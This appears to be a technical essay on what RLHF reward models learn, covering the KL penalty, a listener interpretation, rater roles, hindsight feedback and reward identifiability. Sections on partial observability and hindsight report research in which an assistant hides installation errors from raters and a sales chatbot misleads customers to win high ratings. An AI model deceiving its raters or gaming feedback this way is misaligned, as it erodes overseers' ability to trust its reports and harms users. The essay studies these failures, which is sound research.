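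The third step connects this to the KL penalty and relies mainly on an older result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, begin by noting that without the penalty, the optimal policy would write the single highest-scoring output every time, even if the reward were perfect. They call this distribution collapse and associate it with the repetitive, less fluent text that researchers had seen in several tasks. They accept that a summariser may only need to produce one good summary, but think a range of outputs is still useful, partly because it shows how uncertain the model is.

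With the penalty, Korbak and colleagues interpret the base model as a prior, the reweighting by $\exp(r/\beta)$ as evidence and the ideal policy $\pi^{*}$ as the result of updating on that evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which comes down to rewriting the training objective for a single prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$$

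The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy, so the only way to improve the objective is to move closer to $\pi^{*}$. This is a form of variational inference, in which statisticians train a more convenient distribution to resemble one that is hard to sample from. Earlier research on control as inference used the same mathematics.

Korbak and colleagues also give an example that comes close to Nguyen's idea. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1, then training pushes the policy towards the base model's own distribution of texts, conditional on their being inoffensive. Nguyen's fourth step is to replace "the text is inoffensive" with "the listener infers $z^*$". He takes the base model as the base speaker and sets

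$$L_{\text{ToM}}(z^{*} \mid y, x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The ideal policy is then the bounded speaker, and RLHF trains a network to approximate it. Nguyen compares this to Daniel Kahneman's slow and fast thinking. The base model and the reward model together form the slow system, which evaluates each candidate. The trained policy is the fast system, which has learned to approximate those evaluations and runs without the slow one.

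This division has some practical use because it separates different causes of a bad summary. The base speaker may rarely propose a good one, the reward model may wrongly predict what the listener would infer, or training may have failed to reach its target. Nguyen describes a test for the second fault. Developers sample several candidates from the model and have a person rank them. If the person's choice is much better than the model's, the model of the listener is probably the cause.

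But the algebra would work for any reward. If a developer rewarded short texts by subtracting a point for every word, the ideal policy would still be a base speaker multiplied by an exponential, and nobody would think the word count was a model of a listener. Nguyen makes a related point. Any language model counts as a bounded speaker if it serves as both the base speaker and the listener, because squaring its probabilities doesn't change which output is most likely. He calls that case trivial and values it as a way of thinking about improvements.

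In his account, the reward model is a listener because it learned from human ratings and so predicts how a listener would judge whether an output fits an intention. That is a claim about raters, and the mathematics does not support it.

### Three summaries

Suppose a base model writes only three summaries of a post. The most common is bland and scores 0, the second most common scores 1, and the rarest scores 2. The table shows how often the ideal policy would write each of them.

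| Summary | Base model | Score | Policy, β = 1 | Policy, β = 0.5 | Policy, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 | almost 0 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | almost 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | almost 1 |

When $\beta$ is 1, the listener terms are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing these by their total of 2.15 gives the policy's probabilities. The second summary is the most likely because it scores fairly well and the base model writes it fairly often. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the listener terms are squared, and the third summary is clearly the most likely. When $\beta$ is 0.05, the policy writes the second summary about once for every 160 million times it writes the third.

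Nguyen treats best-of-N selection as another way to obtain the same speaker, with the listener picking from the base speaker's candidates. He sets the listener term to $\exp(r)$, without $\beta$. With four candidates, the three summaries are chosen 13%, 53% and 34% of the time, so the second is the most likely choice, as it was when $\beta$ was 1. With 16 candidates, the third is chosen 81% of the time, and with enough candidates it is chosen practically always. Best-of-N therefore only loosely approximates the bounded speaker. The base model's probabilities matter less as $N$ grows, whereas the writer who keeps or discards her drafts one at a time would reproduce the $\beta = 1$ column however many drafts she wrote.

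### The problem of β

One can also check whether the listener term has the right size. Neither Nguyen nor Korbak and colleagues do this, so the reasoning here is original analysis.

Comparison data can support the listener interpretation if raters choose between outputs in proportion to how strongly each one conveys the intention:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{L(z^{*} \mid y_1, x)}{L(z^{*} \mid y_1, x) + L(z^{*} \mid y_2, x)}$$

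This is the Bradley–Terry model with the listener's probability $L$ as the hidden strength, so $L$ is proportional to $\exp(r)$, where $r$ is the score. Summary A scored 1.1 and summary B scored 0.3, so a listener would be 2.2 times as likely to infer the intention from A as from B.

So the assumption most favourable to Nguyen leads to $\exp(r)$, the term he uses for best-of-N. For RLHF he uses $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the two agree only if $\beta$ is 1. Developers normally set $\beta$ much lower. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* it was 0.05 for both main policies. If one summary scores 1 higher than another, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer it by 2.7 to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.05, Nguyen's listener term is larger for that summary by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

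No real reader is like this hypothetical listener. Because a probability can't be more than 1, the lower-scoring summary would convey the intention to such a listener in at most about two of every billion readings. Yet the reward model predicts that 27 of every 100 raters would choose that summary.

The term $\exp(r/\beta)$ would be correct if raters chose summaries in proportion to $L^{\beta}$. But with $\beta$ at 0.05, they would respond so weakly to what a summary conveys that one ten times as likely to convey the intention would win just 53% of its comparisons. That is hard to believe of raters whom the researchers had trained and monitored.

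It would also be quite a coincidence, because $\beta$ is a setting that developers choose for training the policy and has nothing to do with raters. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a later OpenAI study, generally chose it "in an ad-hoc way" to keep the KL divergence in a range that seemed reasonable, and mostly used 0.02. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, human ratings of the policy were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still used 0.05 as its default. If a developer lowers $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.02, the factor for a score gap of 1 goes from $e^{20}$ to $e^{50}$, so Nguyen's listener changes enormously even though the reward model and the raters stay the same.

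Korbak and colleagues remark that $\beta$ "can be absorbed into $r$", which is harmless for their purposes because a reward can be on any scale in the Bayesian view. But a reward model trained on comparisons already has a scale, because the gaps between its scores are log odds of raters' choices. The 2020 researchers used this scale to interpret the scores of the posters' summaries they had filtered out, which were more than 0.5 lower on average. They explained that this gap made a summary about 1.6 times less likely to be preferred, a figure that equals $e^{0.5}$ and doesn't involve $\beta$.

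There is a good reply, which is to leave the listener at $\exp(r)$ and give $\beta$ to the speaker. The ideal policy can be written as

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot L(z^{*} \mid y, x)^{1/\beta}, \qquad L(z^{*} \mid y, x) \propto \exp\big(r(x, y)\big)$$

This is the standard RSA speaker, a habit term times a listener term raised to the power $\alpha$, with $\alpha = 1/\beta$. The policy and its training are unchanged. The listener now stays the same when a developer changes $\beta$, and best-of-N and reinforcement learning share one listener, whereas Nguyen's version has two. I see no drawback to this change, and it seems clearly to improve Nguyen's argument.

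It implies a very single-minded speaker. The 2020 policies would have an $\alpha$ of 20, and a $\beta$ of 0.01 to 0.02 means an $\alpha$ of 50 to 100. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated speaker with a value of 10 as "nearly-optimal", although that speaker maximises the listener's rewards, so the numbers are not quite on the same scale.

Part of the explanation is probably that summaries are much longer than the utterances in RSA games. Suppose two summaries are each 40 tokens long, and the tokens of one are on average only 61% as probable under the base model as the tokens of the other. Over the whole text, that adds up to a factor of $e^{20}$. Two good summaries could easily differ by this much through their choice of words. If $\beta$ were 1, a score advantage of 1 would offset almost none of this difference, but at 0.05 it cancels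 it exactly. A large exponent may therefore be necessary for the listener to have any real effect on a long text. Shen and colleagues use a formula that divides a fixed total weight between the listener and the base speaker, in which a $\beta$ of 0.05 corresponds to a weight of about 95% on the listener.

The trained policy may also be less extreme than the ideal one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the training once the policy has moved a certain distance. If developers stop early, $1/\beta$ describes the ideal policy but only roughly describes how the trained one behaves.

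The reply fixes the scale of the listener term but doesn't show that raters respond to intentions. If they simply preferred longer summaries, $\exp(r)$ would still give the correct odds for their choices, and the same equations would hold. The poor human ratings at a $\beta$ of 0 are weak evidence that the score is an imperfect guide to what people would infer. A speaker with a perfect model of the listener doesn't need a base speaker, as in Nguyen's first step, so removing the penalty should have improved the ratings. Unstable training could also explain why it lowered them.

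### Do trained policies choose words like such speakers?

If RLHF produces speakers who anticipate a listener, an RSA model should describe their choices reasonably well. *Inside you are many wolves* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) fitted an existing RSA model of polite speech to several language models. Psychologists had developed it to explain how people give feedback on a friend's disappointing cake.

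In each scenario, someone has made something, such as a cake or a poem, and asks for an opinion. The language model is given the speaker's true opinion, on a scale of one to five stars, and picks one of eight replies, including "not good" and "not amazing". To get the literal listener, the researchers asked each language model in a separate task whether each reply was literally true of each number of stars.

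The speaker in the polite-speech model has three goals, and chooses a reply $u$ for a true opinion $s$ in proportion to $\exp(\alpha U)$, where

$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}} \log P_L(s \mid u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, \mathbb{E}_{P_L(s \mid u)}[s] + \omega_{\text{pre}} \log P_L(\varphi \mid u)$$

The first term is high if the listener would infer the right number of stars. The second is high if the listener would infer many stars and so feel good. The third is high if the listener would infer that the speaker strikes a particular balance $\varphi$ between being informative and being kind. A $\varphi$ of 1 is purely informative and 0 is purely kind. Murthy and colleagues looked for the weights $\omega$, the balance $\varphi$ and the rationality parameter $\alpha$ that best reproduced each language model's replies.

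The third term is closest to Nguyen's listener, because its listener infers what the speaker was trying to do. The first term resembles the listener in Shen and colleagues' summariser, because that listener recovers content.

Among commercial models, the average $\alpha$ was 3.5 for Anthropic's, 4.8 for OpenAI's and 6.2 for Google's. Values well above 1 suggest that the three goals, as defined in the study, do influence which reply a model picks. Models that reason before answering also projected a more informative balance than those that don't, with $\varphi$ higher by 0.23 at low reasoning effort and 0.21 at medium effort. The difference between the two effort levels was not significant.

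The researchers then gave the models different aims. When the aim was to make the other person feel good, $\varphi$ fell sharply, the weight on being informative also fell, and the weight on how the speaker comes across rose. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this combination could be a signature of sycophancy, since the speaker tries to look kind but gives little weight to the listener's actual feelings. Such instructions affected the models much more than they affect people. Across the different aims, the weights on informativeness followed the human pattern closely, but the social and presentational weights did not. The models thus resemble people least on the term that comes closest to Nguyen's listener. This doesn't refute Nguyen, since a policy could anticipate its listeners in a way that people don't, but it gives his view little support.

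These commercial models had been through many kinds of training, and their developers don't publish the details. A second experiment tests the effect of RLHF more directly. Murthy and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on two preference datasets. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They fitted the polite-speech model repeatedly during training.

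Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. As one would expect, training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, led to more weight on the listener's feelings than training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset with more varied instructions. This fits the idea that preference training teaches a policy what its listeners care about.

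The starting model mattered more, however. Qwen put more weight on being informative than Llama did, regardless of dataset and method. Both models had already learned to follow instructions, so there is no measurement from before that training. A language model could learn tactful phrasing from human writing alone, and much of the speaker-like behaviour may come from that writing.

PPO and DPO gave similar results on most of the parameters, which might suggest that a separate reward model isn't needed for this behaviour. Murthy and colleagues warn against reading much into the similarity, because their reward model was trained partly on the same two datasets. The one clear difference was that $\varphi$ ended up near 0.7 in all four combinations of model and dataset with PPO, but went almost to 1 for Qwen with DPO.

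Choosing among eight replies is also very different from writing a summary. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) criticizes polite-speech models in general for mostly explaining choices from a short, fixed list. Murthy and colleagues tried having language models write their own alternatives, but the smaller models' sets didn't cover the full range of opinions. They also compared their fitted parameters with randomly chosen ones in the same polite-speech model. That comparison doesn't test whether a simpler rule with no listener in it, such as replying as if the cake deserved one more star, would predict the replies just as well.

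A sharper test would be to train several policies from one base model with different values of $\beta$. If $1/\beta$ acts as the speaker's rationality parameter, the fitted $\alpha$ should rise as $\beta$ falls. Murthy and colleagues used a single KL coefficient of 0.001 for all their PPO runs, so their results do not test this prediction.

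## Is a rater who compares outputs the same as a listener who understands them?

Under the listener interpretation, a rater's choice is a sign of what a listener would infer. But people paid to compare summaries read them, check them and follow someone else's instructions, and each of these activities can lead to a different choice.

### Reader, judge and deputy

A rater can act as a reader, who knows only the output and takes it at face value. A rater who has the source can act as a judge and check the output against it. A rater can also act as a deputy, who applies the developer's standards regardless of personal taste. The same person may take all three roles within a few minutes.

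Summary A of the post about the unpaid loan makes a false claim about the brother's holiday. A reader has no reason to doubt the claim. Because the summary is fluent and specific and ends with a clear question, the reader takes it for an honest, faithful account and comes away with a false belief about the brother. A judge who checks the post finds that the accusation is made up, and may well prefer summary B, which is thin but true. A deputy follows the developer's rules. OpenAI's 2020 list ranked how well a summary represents the post above its accuracy, so a conscientious deputy could choose A while disliking it, but would choose B if the developer put accuracy first.

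Some invented percentages show what this does to a reward model:

| Role | What the rater uses | Share choosing A over B | Score gap the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The summaries | 85% | +1.7 |
| Judge | The summaries and the post | 40% | −0.4 |
| Deputy | The summaries, the post and the rules | 55% | +0.2 |
| Equal mix of all three | | 60% | +0.4 |

The gap of 0.4 from the mixed group correctly predicts how that group will vote, but it doesn't describe any of the three roles.

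The listener in Nguyen's account has the original text, as the judge does, but infers what the writer was trying to do rather than deciding which summary is better. Someone who checks summary A might decide that its writer misread the post in a hurry, and still be sure that the writer was trying to summarise it faithfully. People often recognise the intention behind a failed attempt, so a judge can recognise it and still reject the summary. The score measures inferred intention only if a false claim makes raters doubt what the writer was trying to do, and a record of which summary won doesn't show whether raters had that doubt.

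A choice may not express what the rater values. Lambert and colleagues point out that some behavioural economists think measured preferences partly capture perceived norms, duties and legal constraints, which is a fair description of how a rater chooses when judging on someone else's behalf.

### What raters are there to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a developer should defer to a rater. Under extension, the designers have their own standards but too little time to apply them, so raters do it for them, and a rater who departs from those standards is wrong. Under evidence, a rater's judgement is a reason to believe something that doesn't depend on the designers, either a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's view, such as whether people would find a word offensive. Under authority, the judgement counts because of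 who the raters are. They act as a small legislature that represents the public and can settle how a system should behave, even where there is no correct answer.

Coyne works out whom developers should recruit in each case and how they should check the work. The last column of the table shows what the score would then represent.

| Basis for the judgement | Whom to recruit | How to check the work | What the score represents |
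|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reproduce the designers' choices | Agreement with the designers or among raters | The designers' likely verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among raters | How far informed people lean towards an answer |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Neither kind of agreement | How the community would divide |
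| Authority | A random, representative group | Neither kind of agreement | The likely result of a vote |

The meaning of a score gap depends on what it is evidence about. If a gap of 1 is evidence about a community's preferences, it means about 73% of its members would prefer the first output. If it is evidence about whether a drug dose is correct, it only shows that the raters were unsure, since the dose is either right or wrong.

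The listener interpretation is a claim about how people would understand an output, so it needs evidence about a community. The raters should therefore resemble the people who will read the outputs, and a developer shouldn't drop a rater for an unusual reading, since some real readers will share it. Extension could produce a score that predicts what a few researchers like, whether or not anyone else would understand the output the same way. Under authority, raters could vote for a style without claiming it conveys anything better.

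This is awkward for the summarisation example, because Coyne's survey of well-known projects classifies it as extension. The 2020 researchers aimed for summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". In a 2019 OpenAI study, Ziegler and colleagues taught raters the task partly through about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, and they answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

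Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants comes closer to meeting the conditions for the listener interpretation. Bai and colleagues mostly let raters interpret the two words "as they see fit" and didn't filter raters by agreement. Coyne classes this as evidence, although the researchers also discussed hard cases with raters on Slack, which would have pulled the raters' judgements towards their own. They also chose raters largely for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, so the group was not a representative sample of listeners.

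Coyne also classifies DeepMind's 2022 dialogue project as evidence, because Glaese and colleagues asked raters whether outputs broke rules, such as one against giving financial advice. This classification is debatable because the rules came from the developers, so raters who applied them were arguably extending the developers' judgement. The survey has fewer examples of authority, one of which is jury learning, in which Gordon and colleagues let a developer decide which groups of raters count, and in what proportions.

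Many projects don't tell raters which of these things they are doing. InstructGPT's overall instructions asked raters to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A rater could judge this by company policy, personal opinion or the community's standards. Coyne calls the result fragmentation and suspects it partly explains why raters often agree so little. It would also produce mixed scores like the 0.4 above.

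Extension and evidence usually conflict, but Coyne allows an exception when the designers want to track something beyond their own opinions. The 2020 study may qualify, because a rater who applies the researchers' standard has to imagine someone who reads only the summary. The score would then predict a trained rater's estimate of what a reader would gather from the summary. This is probably the most accurate description of that reward model, and it still involves a listener, though one the rater imagines. However, Coyne advises selecting raters in such cases for their ability to track the target, and OpenAI selected them for agreement with its researchers.

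### When raters can't see everything

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when raters see only part of what a system did. It starts from an established result about raters who see everything. If these raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, their choice probabilities determine how much they value every course of events, apart from a constant that makes no difference.

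Raters who see only part have to choose according to what they believe happened. Up to a constant, the reward model then learns

$$r(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

where $o$ is what the raters see, $B(s \mid o)$ is the probability they give to each course of events $s$ that could lie behind it, and $G(s)$ is how much they would value that course of events if they knew about it.

Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software and can stop error messages from reaching the log that raters read. Suppose, using invented values, that skipping an installation is worth 0 to the raters, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −2, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −4. If the log shows no error, the assistant may have skipped the installation or hidden a failure. Raters who think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure value this log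 at −0.4, so they prefer it to one with a visible error. Raters who put the chance at 60% value it at −2.4 and prefer the visible error, even though the assistant did the same thing in both cases.

The central theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to raters. It compares a policy that is best according to the learned score with one that is truly best, where each falls short by the other's standard. The policy with the best score must then have at least one of two faults relative to the truly best one:

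- *Deceptive inflation*: it looks better to raters, and they overestimate its results by more.
- *Overjustification*: it achieves less, while giving raters less reason to underestimate it.

A doctoral student who spends all of an hour-long meeting describing last week's work, when 15 minutes would do, is overjustifying. The supervisor learns more about the work, but the two of them have no time left to plan the next steps.

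None of this contradicts the listener interpretation. If a score reflects what raters believe happened, that is what we should expect from a model of a listener, and a faithful model of a misled listener will reproduce the listener's mistakes. But we can't infer that an output fulfils the intention from the fact that people would take it to do so. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a theorem with a similar implication for trained systems. If an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable system ends up simulating the evaluation instead of answering honestly.

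One remedy is to model the raters' beliefs and correct for them. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases with raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three cases, one of which they attributed to luck. Even perfect knowledge of the raters' beliefs can leave some uncertainty. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the raters' choices can't show whether they would value those two cases differently.

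Expecting people to assign a probability to every possible course of events is also unrealistic. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that a rater notices features and grades by adding up those they believe are present, each weighted by how much they like it. A rater who can see everything can then still misjudge which features are present.

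In one example, raters grade pieces of code and overlook a security hole in one of them. If they never notice a hole, their grades contain no information about how much they dislike holes. A learner could conclude that they like holes, and the grades would fit just as well. Adding one piece of code with a hole that raters do notice solves the problem. Suppose they give that piece a 2 and the piece with the overlooked hole a 5, believing the two to be otherwise alike. The learner can then infer that a noticed hole lowers the grade by 3 points, so the piece that got a 5 should have got a 2.

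That correction depends on knowing which holes the raters noticed. An ordinary reward model is trained only on the texts and the raters' verdicts, which don't show whether a rater overlooked a hole or doesn't mind holes. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of large language models to represent what people notice, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

Raters in the 2020 study could see everything they needed, because the posts were short. They still had to notice a false claim, and Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models how limited attention affects comparisons:

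$$\text{log odds of choosing } y_1 = d + a \cdot \Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better $y_1$ would seem after careful thought, $a$ is how much attention the difference gets, and $d$ covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. Without such habits, a small difference of 0.3 that gets full attention ($a = 1$) produces a 57% majority, and so does a large difference of 3 that gets a tenth of the attention. Xing calls the first comparison hard because the outputs are close and the second hard because the difference is hidden. The reward model learns the same score gap from both, although the hidden difference may be a serious error in a fluent summary.

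Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three outputs, which could be summaries P, Q and R, in order from best to worst. Suppose Q and R share most of their wording, so R's mistake stands out when raters compare them, while P is so different that its advantages are hard to spot. Raters prefer P to each of the others 60% of the time, but they prefer Q to R 88% of the time. If raters see each pair equally often, the fitted reward model scores Q above P, even with more comparisons of the same kind, because Q's large win over R outweighs its narrow loss to P.

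### Judging now and finding out later

Even a rater who sees and notices everything usually has to decide immediately. Nguyen objects to reward models because words lead people to act, and an immediate judgement leaves out the consequences of those actions. A recipe can look delicious and turn out to be poisonous. A stranger who reads only summary A might advise the woman to confront her brother about the holiday at Sunday's dinner, and the summary's score would not reflect the argument that followed. Nguyen concludes that reward models should become models of the world that can predict what people will do with an output.

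Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried a more modest solution in *RLHS*, showing the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a verdict. In their main experiments, a customer in an imaginary shop needs a television with, say, 8K resolution and sees three options without their specifications. The shop's chatbot has the specifications and answers the customer's questions, and the customer then buys one or leaves.

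The researchers trained chatbots on two kinds of feedback. With immediate feedback, the rater compared two shops' service straight after the conversations. With hindsight feedback, the rater first learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the rater, and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each task. The researchers scored each purchase by its real usefulness. A product that didn't meet the requirement got −1, and buying nothing got 0. A suitable product got the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1.

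In the version with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, immediate feedback produced a chatbot that simulated customers rated highly even though it usually sold them the wrong thing. Its average satisfaction rating was 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, and its usefulness was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and usefulness was 0.18. The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate, since usefulness was still 0.12 when the much smaller chatbot model simulated them itself. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight helps because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so exaggeration can't improve it.

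They then recruited 200 people to shop with two of the chatbots in ten scenarios. People rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return their purchase. The last column gives the share who regretted their decision.

| Chatbot's training | Rating at once | Rating with hindsight | Usefulness | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
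| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's first ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots, although one was far more useful than the other. First ratings had no significant correlation with usefulness for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but they did for the one trained with hindsight, presumably because its answers were more honest and gave people a sound basis for their ratings.

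These numbers are strong evidence that immediate approval can be a poor guide to results, but weaker evidence about reward models. The chatbots in the human study were trained with DPO, without a reward model, and the results with a reward model come from simulated customers. The simulation does look reasonable, since in a separate check on ten scenarios, the simulated rater preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people every time.

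The experiment also combines two problems. Liang and colleagues distinguish poor prediction of the future from the partial views that Lang and colleagues study. But the customers in the experiment couldn't see the product specifications, and hindsight mostly meant revealing one of them, such as the resolution. A developer could have told the rater the resolution before the purchase, so the benefit may come more from checking the specification than from delaying the rating.

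Raters who judge with hindsight can still miss problems. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, although a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the $950 model and it met the requirement, so the rater, who never learned about the alternatives, had no complaint.

Nguyen's objection applies more to the feedback than to the reward model. A reward model can learn from judgments that people make later, if someone collects them. It would then predict a listener's considered opinion, which is closer to what most developers want but further from what the listener would infer on first reading.

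### How far checking can close the gap

Summarisation is a favourable case for the listener interpretation because the source is short and raters can judge most of a summary's quality from the text in front of them. Raters in the 2020 study even had a kind of hindsight, because they first formed beliefs from the summaries, as a reader would, and then found out from the post whether those beliefs were true. A rater who does this carefully is both reader and judge, and instructions that ask about the reader's understanding give a rater standing in for the reader much the same job.

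Raters also don't have to know everything. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) analyses a game in which two systems answer the same question and a judge with imperfect knowledge of the answer picks the system that seems better informed. Truthful answers can be a stable strategy, even though each system is rewarded only for being picked. This still holds when both systems have only partial information, as long as the less informed system's information is a suitably noisier version of the other's. But the result depends on a person actively choosing between the answers. Tying rewards mechanically to the judge's belief that each system is informed would not be a substitute. A reward model also replaces the person's choice with a fixed formula while the policy trains.

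The defence gets weaker as outputs become harder to check. A rater can check a 40-token summary against a Reddit post in a few minutes, but can't check a large program, a summary of a novel or the log of an assistant that has worked overnight as quickly. Raters' beliefs then depend more on the output itself, which makes their position more like a reader's.

Developers could test how much the distinction between comparing outputs and understanding them matters for a given task. They would show the same pairs of outputs to three groups of raters: one without the source, one with the source, and one with the source and the full instructions. They would then train a reward model on each group's choices. If the three models gave similar scores to fluent summaries with one false claim, the distinction would hardly matter for that task.

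## What do comparisons determine, and what do they leave open?

Real raters hurry, miss errors and follow other people's instructions. Suppose instead that raters notice everything and choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and that there are so many of them that we know what share would pick each of any two outputs to the same prompt. These shares determine every score gap within a prompt. If 69% would choose summary A of the post about the unpaid loan over summary B, A's score must be 0.8 higher than B's, whatever network the developer trains. But the shares determine only these gaps, and the listener interpretation depends on more than that.

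### A separate constant for every prompt

A developer can add any number $c(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt $x$, and a different number for each prompt, without changing a single prediction:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r'(x, y_1) - r'(x, y_2) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

Suppose a second post is about whether to tell a landlord about a cat, and its two summaries, C and D, score 0.6 and −0.4. A then has the highest score of the four summaries, at 1.1. Another network might give A and B the same scores as before but give C and D 2.6 and 1.6, which puts A third. Both networks predict that 69% of raters prefer A to B and that 73% prefer C to D, so they have the same loss on every comparison between summaries of the same post. A may summarise its post better than C summarises the other one, but these comparisons are no evidence that it does.

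The 2020 researchers shifted the scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero, but that doesn't help here because it subtracts the same number from every score. A developer could instead subtract the score of each post's own reference summary. Zero would then mean "as good as the poster's own TL;DR", and a careless TL;DR would inflate the scores of all other summaries of that post.

Raters could also compare summaries of different posts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that theory doesn't require both outputs to answer the same prompt. It also argues that mixing prompts can improve the data, because the outputs then tend to differ more in quality. If 62% of raters thought A summarized its post better than C summarized the other, the first network would be right and the second, which predicts 18%, would be wrong. One such pair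 is enough to align the scores for two posts, provided that the Bradley–Terry formula also holds between posts.

Even within a prompt, the comparisons must connect all the outputs, directly or indirectly, to determine their relative rewards. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) considers projects where an AI labels the easy pairs and people label only the hard ones. A reward model can then rank the outputs correctly within each cluster of data, while the reward offset between clusters stays poorly determined.

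### What sets the unit

The size of a gap depends on how noisy the choices are. Let $q$ be the quality of an output in any unit you like, and let $s$ be the amount of noise in raters' choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{q(x, y_1) - q(x, y_2)}{s}\right)$$

The reward model learns quality divided by rater noise, $q/s$, rather than quality $q$ itself. If two summaries differ in quality by 1 and the noise is 1, raters prefer the better one 73% of the time and the reward model's scores differ by 1. With more careful raters, whose noise is 0.5, the same summaries produce a preference of 88% and a score difference of 2. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that multiplying all reward differences and the noise by the same number does not change the comparisons.

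This would matter little if the noise were the same everywhere, because only the unit of the scale would be unknown. It becomes a serious problem when some differences are easier to see than others. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) describe two pairs of responses for which nearly everyone would make the same choice. The first pair is identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one response. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. If 97 of 100 raters choose the better response in each pair, both gaps are 3.5. A wide gap can therefore reflect a large difference in quality or a small one that is easy to see.

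If every rater always picked the better summary, the comparisons would determine only the order of the summaries. The loss would keep falling as the gap between their rewards grew, so no finite gap would fit best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that noisy choices of the Bradley–Terry kind carry more information about the reward than noiseless ones, because the rate of disagreement shows how far apart two options are. They add that many other kinds of noise don't have this property.

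Whitfill and Slocum measured importance directly by asking raters how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. They collected about 25,000 of these judgements, and raters reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. In one pair with a high value (6.34), one response was a full answer about data structures and the other was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair with a low value (0.13) contained two adequate explanations of the nuclear family.

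A model trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on wins and losses, but the comparison isn't very fair because only the first model had learned the scale of the payments. The researchers also argue that the payments don't follow the logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry model implies. But that curve applies to repeated judgements of one pair, and they pooled judgements of many pairs. Their spelling example is more convincing than either statistic.

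A cheaper remedy is to ask raters whether an output meets a fixed standard. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model in which each output has its own quality and its own noise, which comparisons only partly determine. It proves that the answers to two questions of this kind determine both. Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "good" is 1, and that 84% of raters call a summary at least acceptable and 50% call it at least good. If the noise is normally distributed, the summary's quality must be 1 and its noise must have a standard deviation of 1. If 98% had called it acceptable, its quality would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be about 0.5. The two thresholds also remove the unknown constant, as long as "acceptable" means the same thing for every post.

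### One row of the listener's table

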